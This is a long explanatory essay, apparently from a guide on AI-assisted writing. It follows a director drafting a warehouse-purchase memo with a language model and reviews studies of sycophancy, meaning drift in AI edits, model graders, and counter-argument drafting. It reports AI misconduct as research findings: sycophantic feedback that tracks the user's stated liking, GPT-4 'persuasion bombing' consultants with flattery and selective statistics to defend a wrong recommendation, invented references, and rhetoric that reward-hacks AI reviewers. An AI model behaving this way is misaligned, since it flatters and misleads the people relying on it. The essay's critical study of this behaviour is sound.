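An author might hope to notice when a model is too agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. One was the model's ordinary behaviour, and two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth, an "objective" version, was told to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it.

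When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 per cent. Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one (3.7 against 4.3 out of 5). Their ratings of the sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly from those of the ordinary one on any of these measures.

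People seem to notice when agreement is missing, but not when it is excessive. The objective version may also have been less warm, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones. The emails improved by similar amounts whichever version gave the feedback, so the choice of version may not matter much for routine messages.

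Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the endorsing model "objective" or "fair". Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful, but only by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

This counts against the idea that people allow for flattery, since it is hard to correct for a bias one doesn't see. They might still do so out of habit, as they discount advertising without thinking about it. But the director shouldn't rely on having that habit, or on a feeling that the model has been fair. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people's confidence fell in 14 per cent of conversations with the objective version and 4 per cent of those with the ordinary one. Useful help with a memo may sometimes leave its author less confident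 too.

### Asking without showing a preference

If a model fits its help to the author's leaning, the author can try not to reveal it. Stating an opinion is only one way of giving it away:

| Shows the leaning | Hides it |
|---|---|
| I'm leaning towards buying the building next door. What do you think? | A company can buy the building next door or keep renting. What would decide which costs less over three years? |
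| What are the benefits of owning a warehouse? | How do the costs of owning and renting a warehouse differ? |
| I wrote this section on payback. Is it convincing? | This section comes from a memo about a warehouse. Which figures are missing, and which steps don't follow? |
| These invoices show how expensive renting is. | What did the company pay in rent each month, according to these invoices? |

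Some evidence supports each row. Conlon and Schwardmann sent models pairs of opening messages that described the same task but stated opposite leanings. A model was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument in its first reply if the argument suited the stated leaning. For the second row, Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines, where people tend to look up the risks of caffeine, or its benefits, rather than its effects. The results match the wording of the search, and people don't correct for that.

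Naveed and Fain have the clearest figures on asking for feedback. They gave models the same arguments, poems and mathematical work with and without a remark from the user, and used another model to judge which feedback was more positive. If the remark had no effect, the feedback given with it would be more positive half the time. When the user said "I really like" the work, the ordinary model's feedback was more positive in 95 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. The figure was 80 per cent for "I wrote", 46 per cent for "I did not write" and 2 per cent for "I really dislike". Pretending to dislike the work would not solve the problem, because the director would then get harsh feedback that was just as much a response to the remark.

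As for the last row, Iyer describes tests with medical and mathematical questions in which models agreed more often with users who supplied evidence for their claim in advance. Rebuttals that cited sources were the most likely to lead a model to a wrong answer. The director still has to give the model the invoices, but can leave out the conclusion they are meant to support.

Telling the model to judge on the merits also partly helps. With Naveed and Fain's objective version, "I really like" still led to more positive feedback in 65 per cent of comparisons. The director could both hide the leaning and ask the model to hold its position unless it receives new evidence.

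All these results are about what models write. None of the experiments asked people to hide their leaning and then measured what they came to believe. The closest experiment is the number puzzle, where people did best when the examples did not depend on their guess. But they had still told the model their guess, and the examples came from a fixed list. A model answering a neutral question about warehouses will not be as impartial as a random list.

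Hiding a leaning is also harder than it looks. Three paragraphs on the cost of renting and one line on the cost of owning will reveal the director's preference, as will earlier messages in the same chat or a stored profile of the user. The director should start a new chat with any memory feature switched off and describe both options in about the same detail.

If the leaning is too obvious to hide, the director can send the same short question in two separate chats, claiming to favour buying in one and renting in the other, and ask each time for a list of considerations. Considerations on both lists probably don't depend on the stated preference, and any that appear on only one deserve a closer look. This is much quicker than asking for a full memo in favour of renting, but less thorough.

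Once the director asks for a memo that recommends buying, there is nothing left to hide, so the neutral questions have to come first.

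## Comparing drafts to see what the model changed

By the fourth round, the director's memo is shorter, better organised and more forceful than the first draft. Anyone who reads both will notice this, but may not be able to tell whether the case for buying is stronger. To find out, the director has to set the wording aside and compare what each draft claims.

### Making two claim lists

A claim list puts each of a memo's factual claims and inferences on its own line, without the surrounding prose, and marks each as checked or unchecked. The director makes one list for the first draft and one for the last. The director can drop headings and most adjectives but has to keep numbers and words such as "could", "some" and "about" exactly as written, because they determine how much the draft claims.

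The director then puts matching lines side by side and gives each pair one of six marks:

- New evidence: a fact that the first draft did not contain.
- New inference: a conclusion that the first draft did not draw.
- Answered objection: a reason against the recommendation, with a reply to it.
- Dropped qualification: a claim that is stronger because a "may", a "some" or a condition has gone.
- Changed conclusion: a different recommendation, or a firmer one.
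- Rewording: the same claim in other words.

A line counts as checked only if someone has compared it with a document or asked a person who would know. A new figure the model added without a source is therefore unchecked new evidence. A reason for doubt that has been removed entirely counts as a dropped qualification.

An author who wrote an outline before using the model should treat the outline as the first draft. The director had no outline, and the model added ideas about deliveries and growth in its first version. Comparing that version with later drafts won't show those ideas as additions, so the director also needs the notes on where each reason came from.

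### Ten lines from the warehouse memo

Here are ten lines from the director's two lists, with invented details:

| First draft | Fourth draft | Mark | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting space every autumn is expensive | Rented space cost £280,000 last year | New evidence | Yes |
| (nothing) | Buying will save £840,000 in rent over three years | New inference | No |
| Buying and fitting out the building would cost £600,000 | The building requires a one-off investment of £600,000 | Rewording | No |
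| The building is next door | Because the building is next door, it will cost little to run | New inference | No |
| The purchase could pay back within three years | The purchase will pay back within three years | Dropped qualification | No |
| Some customers may get faster deliveries | Customers will get faster deliveries | Dropped qualification | No |
| (nothing) | Faster deliveries will bring in new orders | New inference | No |
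| Local rents might rise | Local rents are rising | Dropped qualification | No |
| The building would give the company room to grow | The building positions the company for growth | Rewording | No |
| The company should consider buying the building | The company should buy the building this spring | Changed conclusion | – |

Eight of the ten lines claim more than they did in the first draft, and a document supports only one of those eight. If the invoices justify a move from 0.60 to 0.70, the director has to find support for the other fifteen points in the three new inferences, because removing a "might" doesn't justify any increase.

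One of those inferences, the £840,000, is useful. It is three times last year's rent, so it assumes that the rent will not change, and it leaves out running costs. But once the director has written it down, anyone can subtract the £600,000 price and see that £240,000 is left for running costs. An argument can improve in this way without any new facts. The memo then claims that the building will cost little to run, without addressing whether £240,000 would be enough.

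No line in the last draft raises an objection and answers it. A line admitting that the building could stand empty out of season, and answering that problem with a tenant's written commitment, would probably have been the most valuable in the memo.

The marks depend on judgement, and the director has a stake in them. "Local rents are rising" sounds like a fact one could look up, so the director could easily mark it as new evidence. A colleague with no interest in the purchase would be a better marker. The totals also depend on how finely someone splits the lines, so "one in ten" is not a score worth reporting to the committee.

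### Why the lines need to be side by side

A change from "could" to "will" is easy to spot when nothing else has changed, but much harder, at least for a model, when someone has rewritten the whole text. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one phrase in each of 80 short passages, for example from "some streams" to "all streams", and asked four models whether the altered passage still meant the same as the original. Kaliutau then had a model reword everything except the altered sentence, and asked again.

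| Model judging | Wrongly approved, one phrase changed | Wrongly approved, rest reworded too | Same rewordings, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

The checklist required the models to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause. Without it, DeepSeek noted a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in one reworded passage but still approved it. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage.

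Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the rewordings and found other possible changes of meaning in 20 of them. If anything, those changes gave the models more reason to reject the passages. The experiment tested small, cheap models and no people, so a careful human reader may do better. With the checklist, GLM also wrongly rejected eight of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading.

Models often drop qualifications even when nobody asks for a more confident text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrote them for newspaper readers or patients. Between 38 and 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, as did up to 75 per cent of the newspaper versions. Most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise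 the certainty as to lower it. Instructions to preserve the original certainty helped but did not solve the problem.

Repeated paraphrasing can make this worse. When a small Claude model paraphrased the medical sentences, 20 per cent sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40 per cent after five. With the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. Belem and colleagues used another model to judge how certain the wording seemed. Its judgements matched the average human view more closely than a typical person's did, though people often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain.

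Facts can also change by accident. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models pairs of tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and then merging it again. The three best models they tested had lost or damaged 7 to 11 per cent of the content after four steps and about a quarter after twenty. Those tasks were harder than tightening a memo, and newer models may make fewer errors. The results are still a good reason to compare the figures even in lines that look merely reworded, because a sentence in which £600,000 has become £60,000 will read just as well.

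### When the text moves away from its author

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which the text seems to have moved away from its author's position. A model that tailors its help to the author does nearly the opposite, giving a firmer version of what the author already thinks.

In the first study, 100 people in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers chose 55 of them at random and let them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, and 12 refused to let the model generate any of it. The others had the model write at least 40 per cent of the text. Among these heavy users, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30 per cent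 of the unaided essays had been neutral (an invented figure), about 51 per cent of the heavy users' essays would have been.

Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. Essays by lighter users resembled unaided ones.

The result is weaker because the researchers did not decide who became a heavy user. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to leave the essay to a model, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The study used GPT-4o to judge the position each essay took, but did not measure whether the argument for it was sound.

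The second study avoids self-selection. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to three models, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar. They then used software that represents each text as a point in space, with texts of similar content close together.

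The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and nearly all in the same direction, to a region that contained no human essays. Requests to expand or complete an essay had the largest effect, but even requests for minimal edits or grammar corrections shifted the essays noticeably.

One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. On a claim list, these edits would appear as one changed inference and one dropped qualification. In another essay, GPT-5-mini removed a list of four arguments against self-driving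 cars during a general revision.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count, so it is less clear how often this happened. The distances between points also reflect wording, which the models changed a great deal, removing between 31 and 56 per cent of the pronouns even with minimal edits. The study is therefore strong evidence of a combined change in style and content, but weaker evidence of how many arguments changed. It also did not measure whether the arguments were sound.

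These results are consistent with the evidence on sycophancy. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, every model received the writer's position in some form, and its paragraphs made writers seem more extreme. The essay writers could ask for an essay on money and happiness without giving a position, and a model with no position to follow may well default to a balanced answer. With the student essays, the model had a position to follow but was asked to edit, and its revisions drifted towards approval of self-driving cars. So a model probably follows an author who makes their wishes plain, as the director did, and otherwise shifts the text towards its own defaults. An author who asks a model to tidy up a memo could find that it has removed the caution or turned a firm recommendation into a survey of options.

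Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people without a model drew more on personal experience. In a business memo, somebody has to add each statistic to the claim list and find its source, even though the shift toward this kind of evidence may look like an improvement.

### What models do when asked to improve an argument

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several freely available models to improve student essays and other short argumentative texts, then compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. The models shortened the texts by between 5 and 37 per cent, mostly by merging sentences, except in one collection of very short texts. The model they studied most closely, a version of Llama 3.1, left the longer texts with about three to nine fewer sentences that served as premises. Some of those premises remained as parts of merged sentences,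 but the software used for counting could not show how many.

Ratings for coherence and persuasiveness, which also came from models, went up in nearly every case. Two human reviewers who did not know which version was which preferred the improved one 79 per cent of the time.

Huber and Niklaus also read a sample of the texts and found no sign that Llama was checking the logic. One student had argued that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs. Llama neither explained this odd claim nor removed it. When an original text cited references, Llama sometimes added invented ones. Huber and Niklaus conclude that argument quality generally improved, but they note in their limitations section that they measured language and not logical soundness. The improvement they found is mainly in style, and the models they tested are now old.

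Röttger and colleagues measured readers' impressions, and their results show more clearly how style affects readers. Readers rated paragraphs written with AI as 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale, and 9.5 points clearer. In two follow-up experiments in June 2026, these impressions affected what people did. Readers who could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author gave about 1.6 pence more to authors who had used AI. The AI paragraphs also moved readers' own opinions by 1.4 points more than the human ones. They had no clear advantage in persuasion where the model had changed readers' impressions only slightly, but a 2.9-point advantage where it had changed them a lot.

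The study did not assess whether the paragraphs were sound, so some of the added information may have been true and relevant. But the committee may find the director's fourth draft far more informative than the first, even if it adds only one checked fact.

### Why a model's grade is not enough

It would be quicker to paste both drafts into a new chat and ask which one argues better, and some evidence supports this. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model that compared arguments on one topic agreed with the majority of human readers 72 per cent of the time, while any two readers agreed 56 per cent of the time. Models also respond to content. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, models judged two versions of a legal case, one by a model that had the arguments from the original case and one by the same model without them. The informed version won more often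 in all eight comparisons, though the advantage was small.

Agreement with readers is the wrong test, however, if the readers are responding to style. Ocampo and colleagues tested twelve models, and on logic the best one matched the human choice in 53 per cent of pairs. Always choosing the first argument would have matched it in 48 per cent. These were not leading models, and even a perfect model could not have scored very high because only one person had judged each pair.

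A professional exam shows more clearly what model graders miss. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o and an official examining committee both marked answers that several models had written for a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o gave every answer a higher mark than the committee did. Its marks for the best and worst answers differed by five points, while the committee's marks for the worst answer and one of the better ones differed by 29. The two roughly agreed about style, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found. In another legal study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges' scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. Nearly all the human scores were high, though, which makes a strong correlation hard to achieve.

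Models newer than GPT-4o also reward presentation. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 scientific papers with instructions to keep the findings and change only the presentation. Five models then reviewed them. Putting more emphasis on the evidence already in a paper raised its overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing it down lowered the score by 0.30. For comparison, telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36. The effects varied a lot between models and were sometimes negative, so no style of writing raises scores every time. Li and colleagues did not check that each sentence kept its meaning, and a few of the rewrites may have changed the content. Still, a model that prefers the director's fourth draft could be responding to a better presentation of the same single fact.

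The bias is probably largest when an author asks a model to compare their own outline with the model's version of it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a 2025 experiment in which five models chose between a human and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. For products, each model chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 per cent of the time. Asking a different company's model probably wouldn't avoid this bias. Żatuchin found no clear sign that models favoured their own writing over other models', and the data make an extra preference of more than about four percentage points unlikely. In a typical set of comparisons, the model's choice also depended only on the order of the descriptions in about 40 per cent of cases.

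A model is more useful for finding differences than for grading them. The director can give it both drafts and ask for every pair of sentences that differ in a fact, a number, a qualification or a conclusion. It should quote them word for word, because a summary may drop the qualifications the director is looking for. Kaliutau also recommends keeping the original wording next to the edited sentence. The director then assigns the marks and looks for the documents. This will still miss some changes. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 how similar two versions of a document were, its scores accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in their own detailed measure. The director should therefore compare the most important lines by hand, starting with every figure in the payback sum.

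## Making the opposite case

The director's two claim lists show how the case for buying changed between the first draft and the last, but not what the same model would have written for the other side. To find that out, the director can make the opposite case by drafting a memo for the rejected option with the same model and the same effort as the original. Here that option is to keep renting, under a three-year fixed-price contract.

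### An author persuaded twice

In a post on X, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) described drafting a blog post and then spending four hours improving its argument with a language model. He found the result "so convincing". Then, for fun, he asked the model to argue the opposite. The counterargument demolished his own and convinced him that the opposite was true.

Karpathy didn't give the blog post's topic or say which position was right. But if one more request could reverse his opinion, the four hours had probably given him little evidence for it. His new opinion may have been no better supported, since it came from the same model after much less work. He concluded that models can argue extremely well in almost any direction, and that people can use this to form their own opinions if they ask for more than one side.

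In *I love to be right*, the newsletter writer Ruben describes pasting each finished issue into Claude and asking it to argue against everything in it. One week the issue was about this habit and Karpathy's post. Claude's criticism sounded so good that Ruben almost rewrote the whole issue before noticing that the same thing was happening again. Ruben advises readers to step away from the chat and ask whether they were wrong or had only lost an argument.

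We can't tell from two anecdotes how often this happens. Both authors also read the opposing argument last, which may have made it more persuasive. When Carro and colleagues staged debates between two copies of a model, they had both sides argue at the same time, because earlier researchers had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. A director who spends an afternoon with the memo for buying and then reads a polished memo for renting could swing too far towards renting.

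### How to make it

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a fact sheet. It contains the price, the rental invoices and everything else that someone has checked, including facts that count against buying. It leaves out the finished memo and any claim the model added without a source.
2. Open a new session with the same model, without the earlier conversation and with any memory feature switched off, and paste in the fact sheet.
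3. Ask for a memo to the committee that recommends renting, written as if by someone who wants that option to win.
4. Revise the memo for as many rounds as the original, with matching requests.
5. Make a claim list for each memo and compare the lists, not the prose.

The director doesn't need to hide a leaning in this session, because the request specifies which side the model will take. The new session still matters because the old one contains four drafts in favour of buying, and a model that can see them may write a rebuttal, as Claude did for Ruben. A rebuttal is useful for finding weak lines in the original memo, but a case for renting should also include its own reasons, such as what the landlord might offer in return for a three-year contract.

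Matching requests are easy to write because the director can adapt them from the first chat. "Make the section on payback stronger" becomes "make the section on cost stronger", and the renting memo also gets a final round of edits to make it shorter and more confident. Equal effort has to include looking for facts. The director searched the files for invoices to support the case for buying, so should phone the landlord when drafting the case for renting. A colleague would be better placed to steer this memo, since the director may accept a weak paragraph about renting.

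Part of the comparison might look like this, with invented details:

| Question | Memo for buying | Memo for renting | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent over three years | £840,000, at last year's rate | £690,000, at a fixed £230,000 a year | A written offer from the landlord |
| Running costs | Low, because the building is next door | At least £60,000 a year | Quotes for maintenance and insurance |
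| Use outside the autumn | (nothing) | Empty for nine months a year | A signed commitment from a tenant |
| Faster deliveries | Will bring in new orders | Will make no difference to orders | Calls to the largest customers |

Neither memo has a source for its claims about running costs or deliveries, so rereading them won't show which is right. The line on rent matters most. If the landlord accepts £230,000 a year, buying the warehouse avoids £690,000 in rent over three years, compared with £840,000 at last year's rent. After the £600,000 price, that leaves £30,000 a year for running costs, whereas at last year's rent the company could have afforded £80,000. The best alternative in the director's record was a fixed-price contract, which no draft of the original memo mentioned.

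### Reading the four possible results

Before settling any of these questions, the director can note whether each memo was convincing. There are four possible results. How much each should change the director's credence depends on how well the model can argue for a bad option. Suppose, as in the earlier likelihood-ratio calculation, that it can write a convincing memo for the better option 95 per cent of the time and for the worse option 85 per cent of the time. Suppose also that its success with one memo doesn't depend on its success with the other. Starting from 0.60, the results would then mean:

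| Which memo convinces | Chance if the warehouse will pay back | Chance if it won't | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 81% | 0.60 |
| Only the one for buying | 14% | 4% | 0.83 |
| Only the one for renting | 4% | 14% | 0.31 |
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 0.60 |

Both memos will usually convince the director, and they are equally likely to do so whichever option is better. The director has therefore learned that the model argues well, but nothing about the warehouse. The buying memo alone would have justified a small rise to 0.63, but the two memos together don't justify any change. The director should go back to the recorded 0.60, adjust it for facts that someone has checked, such as the invoices, and spend the remaining time on the questions where the two claim lists disagree.

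If only the memo for buying convinces the director, the director's confidence of 0.85 is nearly justified, provided that the memo for renting was judged fairly. A director who wants the building may find any case for renting weak. The same result would then be almost as likely for a bad warehouse as for a good one, so it would be much weaker evidence than the table implies. A colleague who read both memos without knowing the director's preference could give a more reliable answer.

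When a memo for renting convinces a director who wanted to buy, it is harder to dismiss, because the director had reason to look for faults in it. But reversing the recommendation on that basis alone would repeat Karpathy's experience. The director should find the claim that changed their mind and check it. If that claim was about the fixed-price contract, one call to the landlord may be enough.

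When neither memo convinces the director, their level of confidence doesn't change, but they have still learned that the available facts aren't enough to support either recommendation. It may be best to rent for one more autumn while someone gets quotes for the running costs.

### Why questioning the model in the original chat may fail

A study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests that asking the model in the original chat whether it is sure about the payback can backfire, though it would be quicker. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes how 72 consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The task appears to be the brand case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong in the firm's 2023 experiment.

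The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, classified GPT-4's replies and found a pattern they call persuasion bombing. When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first sent more statistics that supported it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the recommendation. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of logical arguments, claims to credibility and friendly remarks about working together.

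Accounts of the study's size differ. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. Probably 244 people used the model and 72 of them tried to check it. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 attempts to check, or only about one for every 33 prompts.

The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 is an old model, from 2023, and doubted that the task has a correct answer. That doubt seems too strong if this is the same brand case, since most consultants without AI found the answer the researchers had built into it. He also wrote that a business student might defend their analysis against a professor, and that a model told to "validate" its answer does what people do. This remark is useful because asking a model to confirm a recommendation invites a defense of it.

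Newer models still often keep their position while sounding as if they have given way. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for facts, explanations and advice, then challenged every answer with a scripted objection such as "That's baseless". The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of the 32,340 replies, softened it in 18 per cent and dropped or replaced it in most of the rest. But 85 per cent of the replies apologised to the user, praised them or agreed with them in some way, and only 2.3 per cent openly resisted. Of the replies that explicitly apologised, 59 per cent kept the claim unchanged.

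About 96 per cent of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, and the objections contained no new evidence, so a good model should usually have kept its answer. Recommendations are harder to judge because they had no answer key. Models kept a recommendation 9.4 percentage points more often than usual when the user questioned its evidence. A director who asks "What is this payback estimate based on?" may therefore get the same estimate with more explanation.

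Other models give in too easily. A small DeepSeek model abandoned its claim in 40 per cent of replies, compared with 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. In an older experiment that Alnasser and colleagues cite, models reversed their answers about 46 per cent of the time when asked "Are you sure?", and became less accurate on average. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested similar challenges on small models and found that whether they gave in or corrected themselves depended on the length of the reply.

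Part of the trouble is that what the model has already written stays in its input. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had models choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, sometimes after giving the model advice that supposedly came from another model and stating how reliable that other model was. A version of Google's Gemma 3 changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5 per cent when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". When its first choice was visible and the advice agreed with it or was blank, the model never changed its answer.

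Some of the changes made when the answer was hidden were random variation, and a quiz about latitudes is very different from a memo. The models also lost more confidence after contrary advice than Bayes' rule would justify, so the same model can stick too firmly to its answer and also give too much weight to objections. In the director's original chat, however, the model's earlier text and the director's obvious preference both favour buying. A new session removes the earlier text, and a request for the opposite case replaces the preference.

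None of these studies compared a memo arguing the opposite case from a new session with one from the original chat. Karpathy's example shows that a direct request to argue the other side can produce a strong argument, and he may have made that request in the original chat.

### Whether considering the opposite works

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) credits Francis Bacon with noticing that people neglect possibilities that conflict with what they believe. It reports two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This may help explain why general warnings about a model's bias have worked so poorly, since a warning doesn't give the author anything else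 to think about.

Later research applied the technique to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against such a number were less influenced by it. The effect can be small in business decisions. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes an experiment in which some participants first saw a high figure for a supplier. Those who then considered the opposite put the chance of using the supplier again at 68 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who didn't, a difference that would narrowly miss statistical significance under the usual two-sided test. They also rated the supplier lower on cost, but their ratings of its service did not clearly differ.

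When a model writes the opposite case, it supplies the opposing arguments, whereas in this kind of research people often think them up themselves. Some evidence suggests that supplied arguments can work too. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* dealt with people who keep believing a study's result after learning that the study was fabricated. Participants in one treatment wrote at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, and those in another read three and spent time considering them. According to a follow-up paper, *Enhancing misinformation correction*, reading supplied arguments works better than an older technique in which people explain both possibilities themselves before seeing the claim. These participants had no project of their own to defend, so the director may be harder to persuade.

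In recent experiments, models have played devil's advocate by arguing against the favoured option. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes earlier work in which models argued against either an AI system's recommendation or a group's majority opinion. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of decision-making groups had a model argue against the prevailing view. One said that it "wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described the model's effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought it was better to save the energy if the outcome was the same either way. The researchers hypothesise that too much opposition could overload a group and make its decisions worse.

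The debates that Carro and colleagues staged are the closest test of reading both sides. People who began with less confidence benefited more, which suggests that reading both sides would help a director at 0.60 more than one already at 0.85. But the debates were about scientific developments that the model knew well and the participants didn't. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer. The model knows a lot about leases and depreciation, but less than the director about this landlord and this building. Two memos written from the same fact sheet can reveal a neglected cost or a missing step, but they can't supply a missing quote.

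### Token dissent

A committee member could object that an assigned opponent won't argue seriously. The director wants a case for renting only to say there was one, the model produces two pages of mild reservations, and everyone feels more comfortable about buying. The procedure would then have made things worse, because the director could cite it as a reason for confidence.

An author who asks a model only for "any concerns" risks getting mild reservations. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that some models object when users state false information, but with mixed signals and indirect wording. In its experiment with human participants, the models' replies didn't correct or prevent misconceptions. Telling the model to write as an advocate should produce a more forceful memo, since it no longer has to object and please the user in the same paragraph.

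Sincerity is less of a problem with a model than with a human opponent, because the model has no more stake in buying than in renting and wrote both memos on request. The person directing it may favor one side, though. The best check is to find someone at the company who really prefers renting, perhaps in the finance department, and ask whether the memo for renting includes their strongest reason. If it doesn't, the memo isn't finished. The committee could also ask for the requests from both sessions to see whether one memo got four rounds of work and the other got one.

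### False balance

Putting equal effort into both cases could also make a bad option look reasonable. If a haulage firm has agreed in writing to rent the floor space, and the landlord has refused to offer a fixed price, the evidence clearly favours buying. A fluent memo for renting might still make the committee think the question is open.

Psychological research on the technique gives some grounds for this worry. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* discusses two possible reasons why considering the opposite makes judgements less extreme. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. They could do either without weighing the evidence better, so someone whose confidence was justified would move towards the middle just as an overconfident person would.

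For this reason the director should compare claim lists and, if both memos are convincing, return to 0.60 instead of splitting the difference at 0.50. The two cases don't deserve equal weight in the decision just because equal effort went into writing them. After checking, one list may contain eight supported claims that bear on the payback and the other only two, and the director should say so. The committee needs one memo that includes the strongest argument for renting, the facts on which the two cases disagreed, and what the director found out about each, rather than two rival memos of the same length.

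Making the opposite case probably isn't worth another hour for a small or easily reversed decision, but that hour is easier to justify when the decision is about a £600,000 building.

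## Using fresh readers to separate a better argument from commitment

When the director compares claim lists or drafts the case for renting, they are still judging their own memo. People who didn't help draft it can give a more independent answer. If colleagues who also start at 0.60 read the memo and become as sure as the director, its contents could explain the director's confidence. If their confidence barely changes, something else probably explains most of the director's.

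This test is built from the designs of other experiments, mostly about political opinions and conspiracy theories. Nobody seems to have tried it on a business memo, so how well it would work there is unknown.

### Running the test

The director first writes a one-page brief. It describes the two options, states the claim from the record, and lists what the director knew before drafting, including the reasons for doubt and the rent, which the director remembered as about £250,000. Readers need that figure because someone who had assumed £280,000 all along would learn nothing from the invoices.

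A colleague gives the brief to people with no stake in the purchase, asks each for a credence, and keeps those who answer between 0.50 and 0.70. The colleague then randomly splits them into two groups. One group reads only the checked lines of the claim list, including any that count against buying, while the other reads the full memo. Everyone then gives a second credence without discussing it or learning the director's credence.

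People who answer the same question twice may change their answer for no particular reason. To measure this, the colleague can give a few readers a memo on another subject and ask them about the warehouse again. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used a similar control in *Just the Facts*, which tested whether talking to a model makes people doubt a conspiracy theory they believe. Belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 among people who discussed the theory, and by 1.4 among people who chatted about something else. Röttger and colleagues also included off-topic paragraphs when they measured how much political writing changed readers' views.

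Comparing a claim list with a full memo tests how much persuasion remains when one possible cause is removed. Costello and colleagues tested several features of their conversations this way. In their first experiment, the standard version of GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points. A version told to inform people rather than persuade them lowered it by 11.6, but one told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8. Most of the effect seems to have come from the evidence and arguments.

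A bare claim list removes more than Costello and colleagues' information-only version did, since their model could still explain why each fact mattered. They also found no clear drop in the model's effect when they told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Telling readers that the memo argues for buying therefore probably won't spoil the test.

### The warehouse numbers

Suppose the results are as follows. The figures are invented, and those for readers are averages.

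| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the checked claims | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Readers of the full memo | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Director | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

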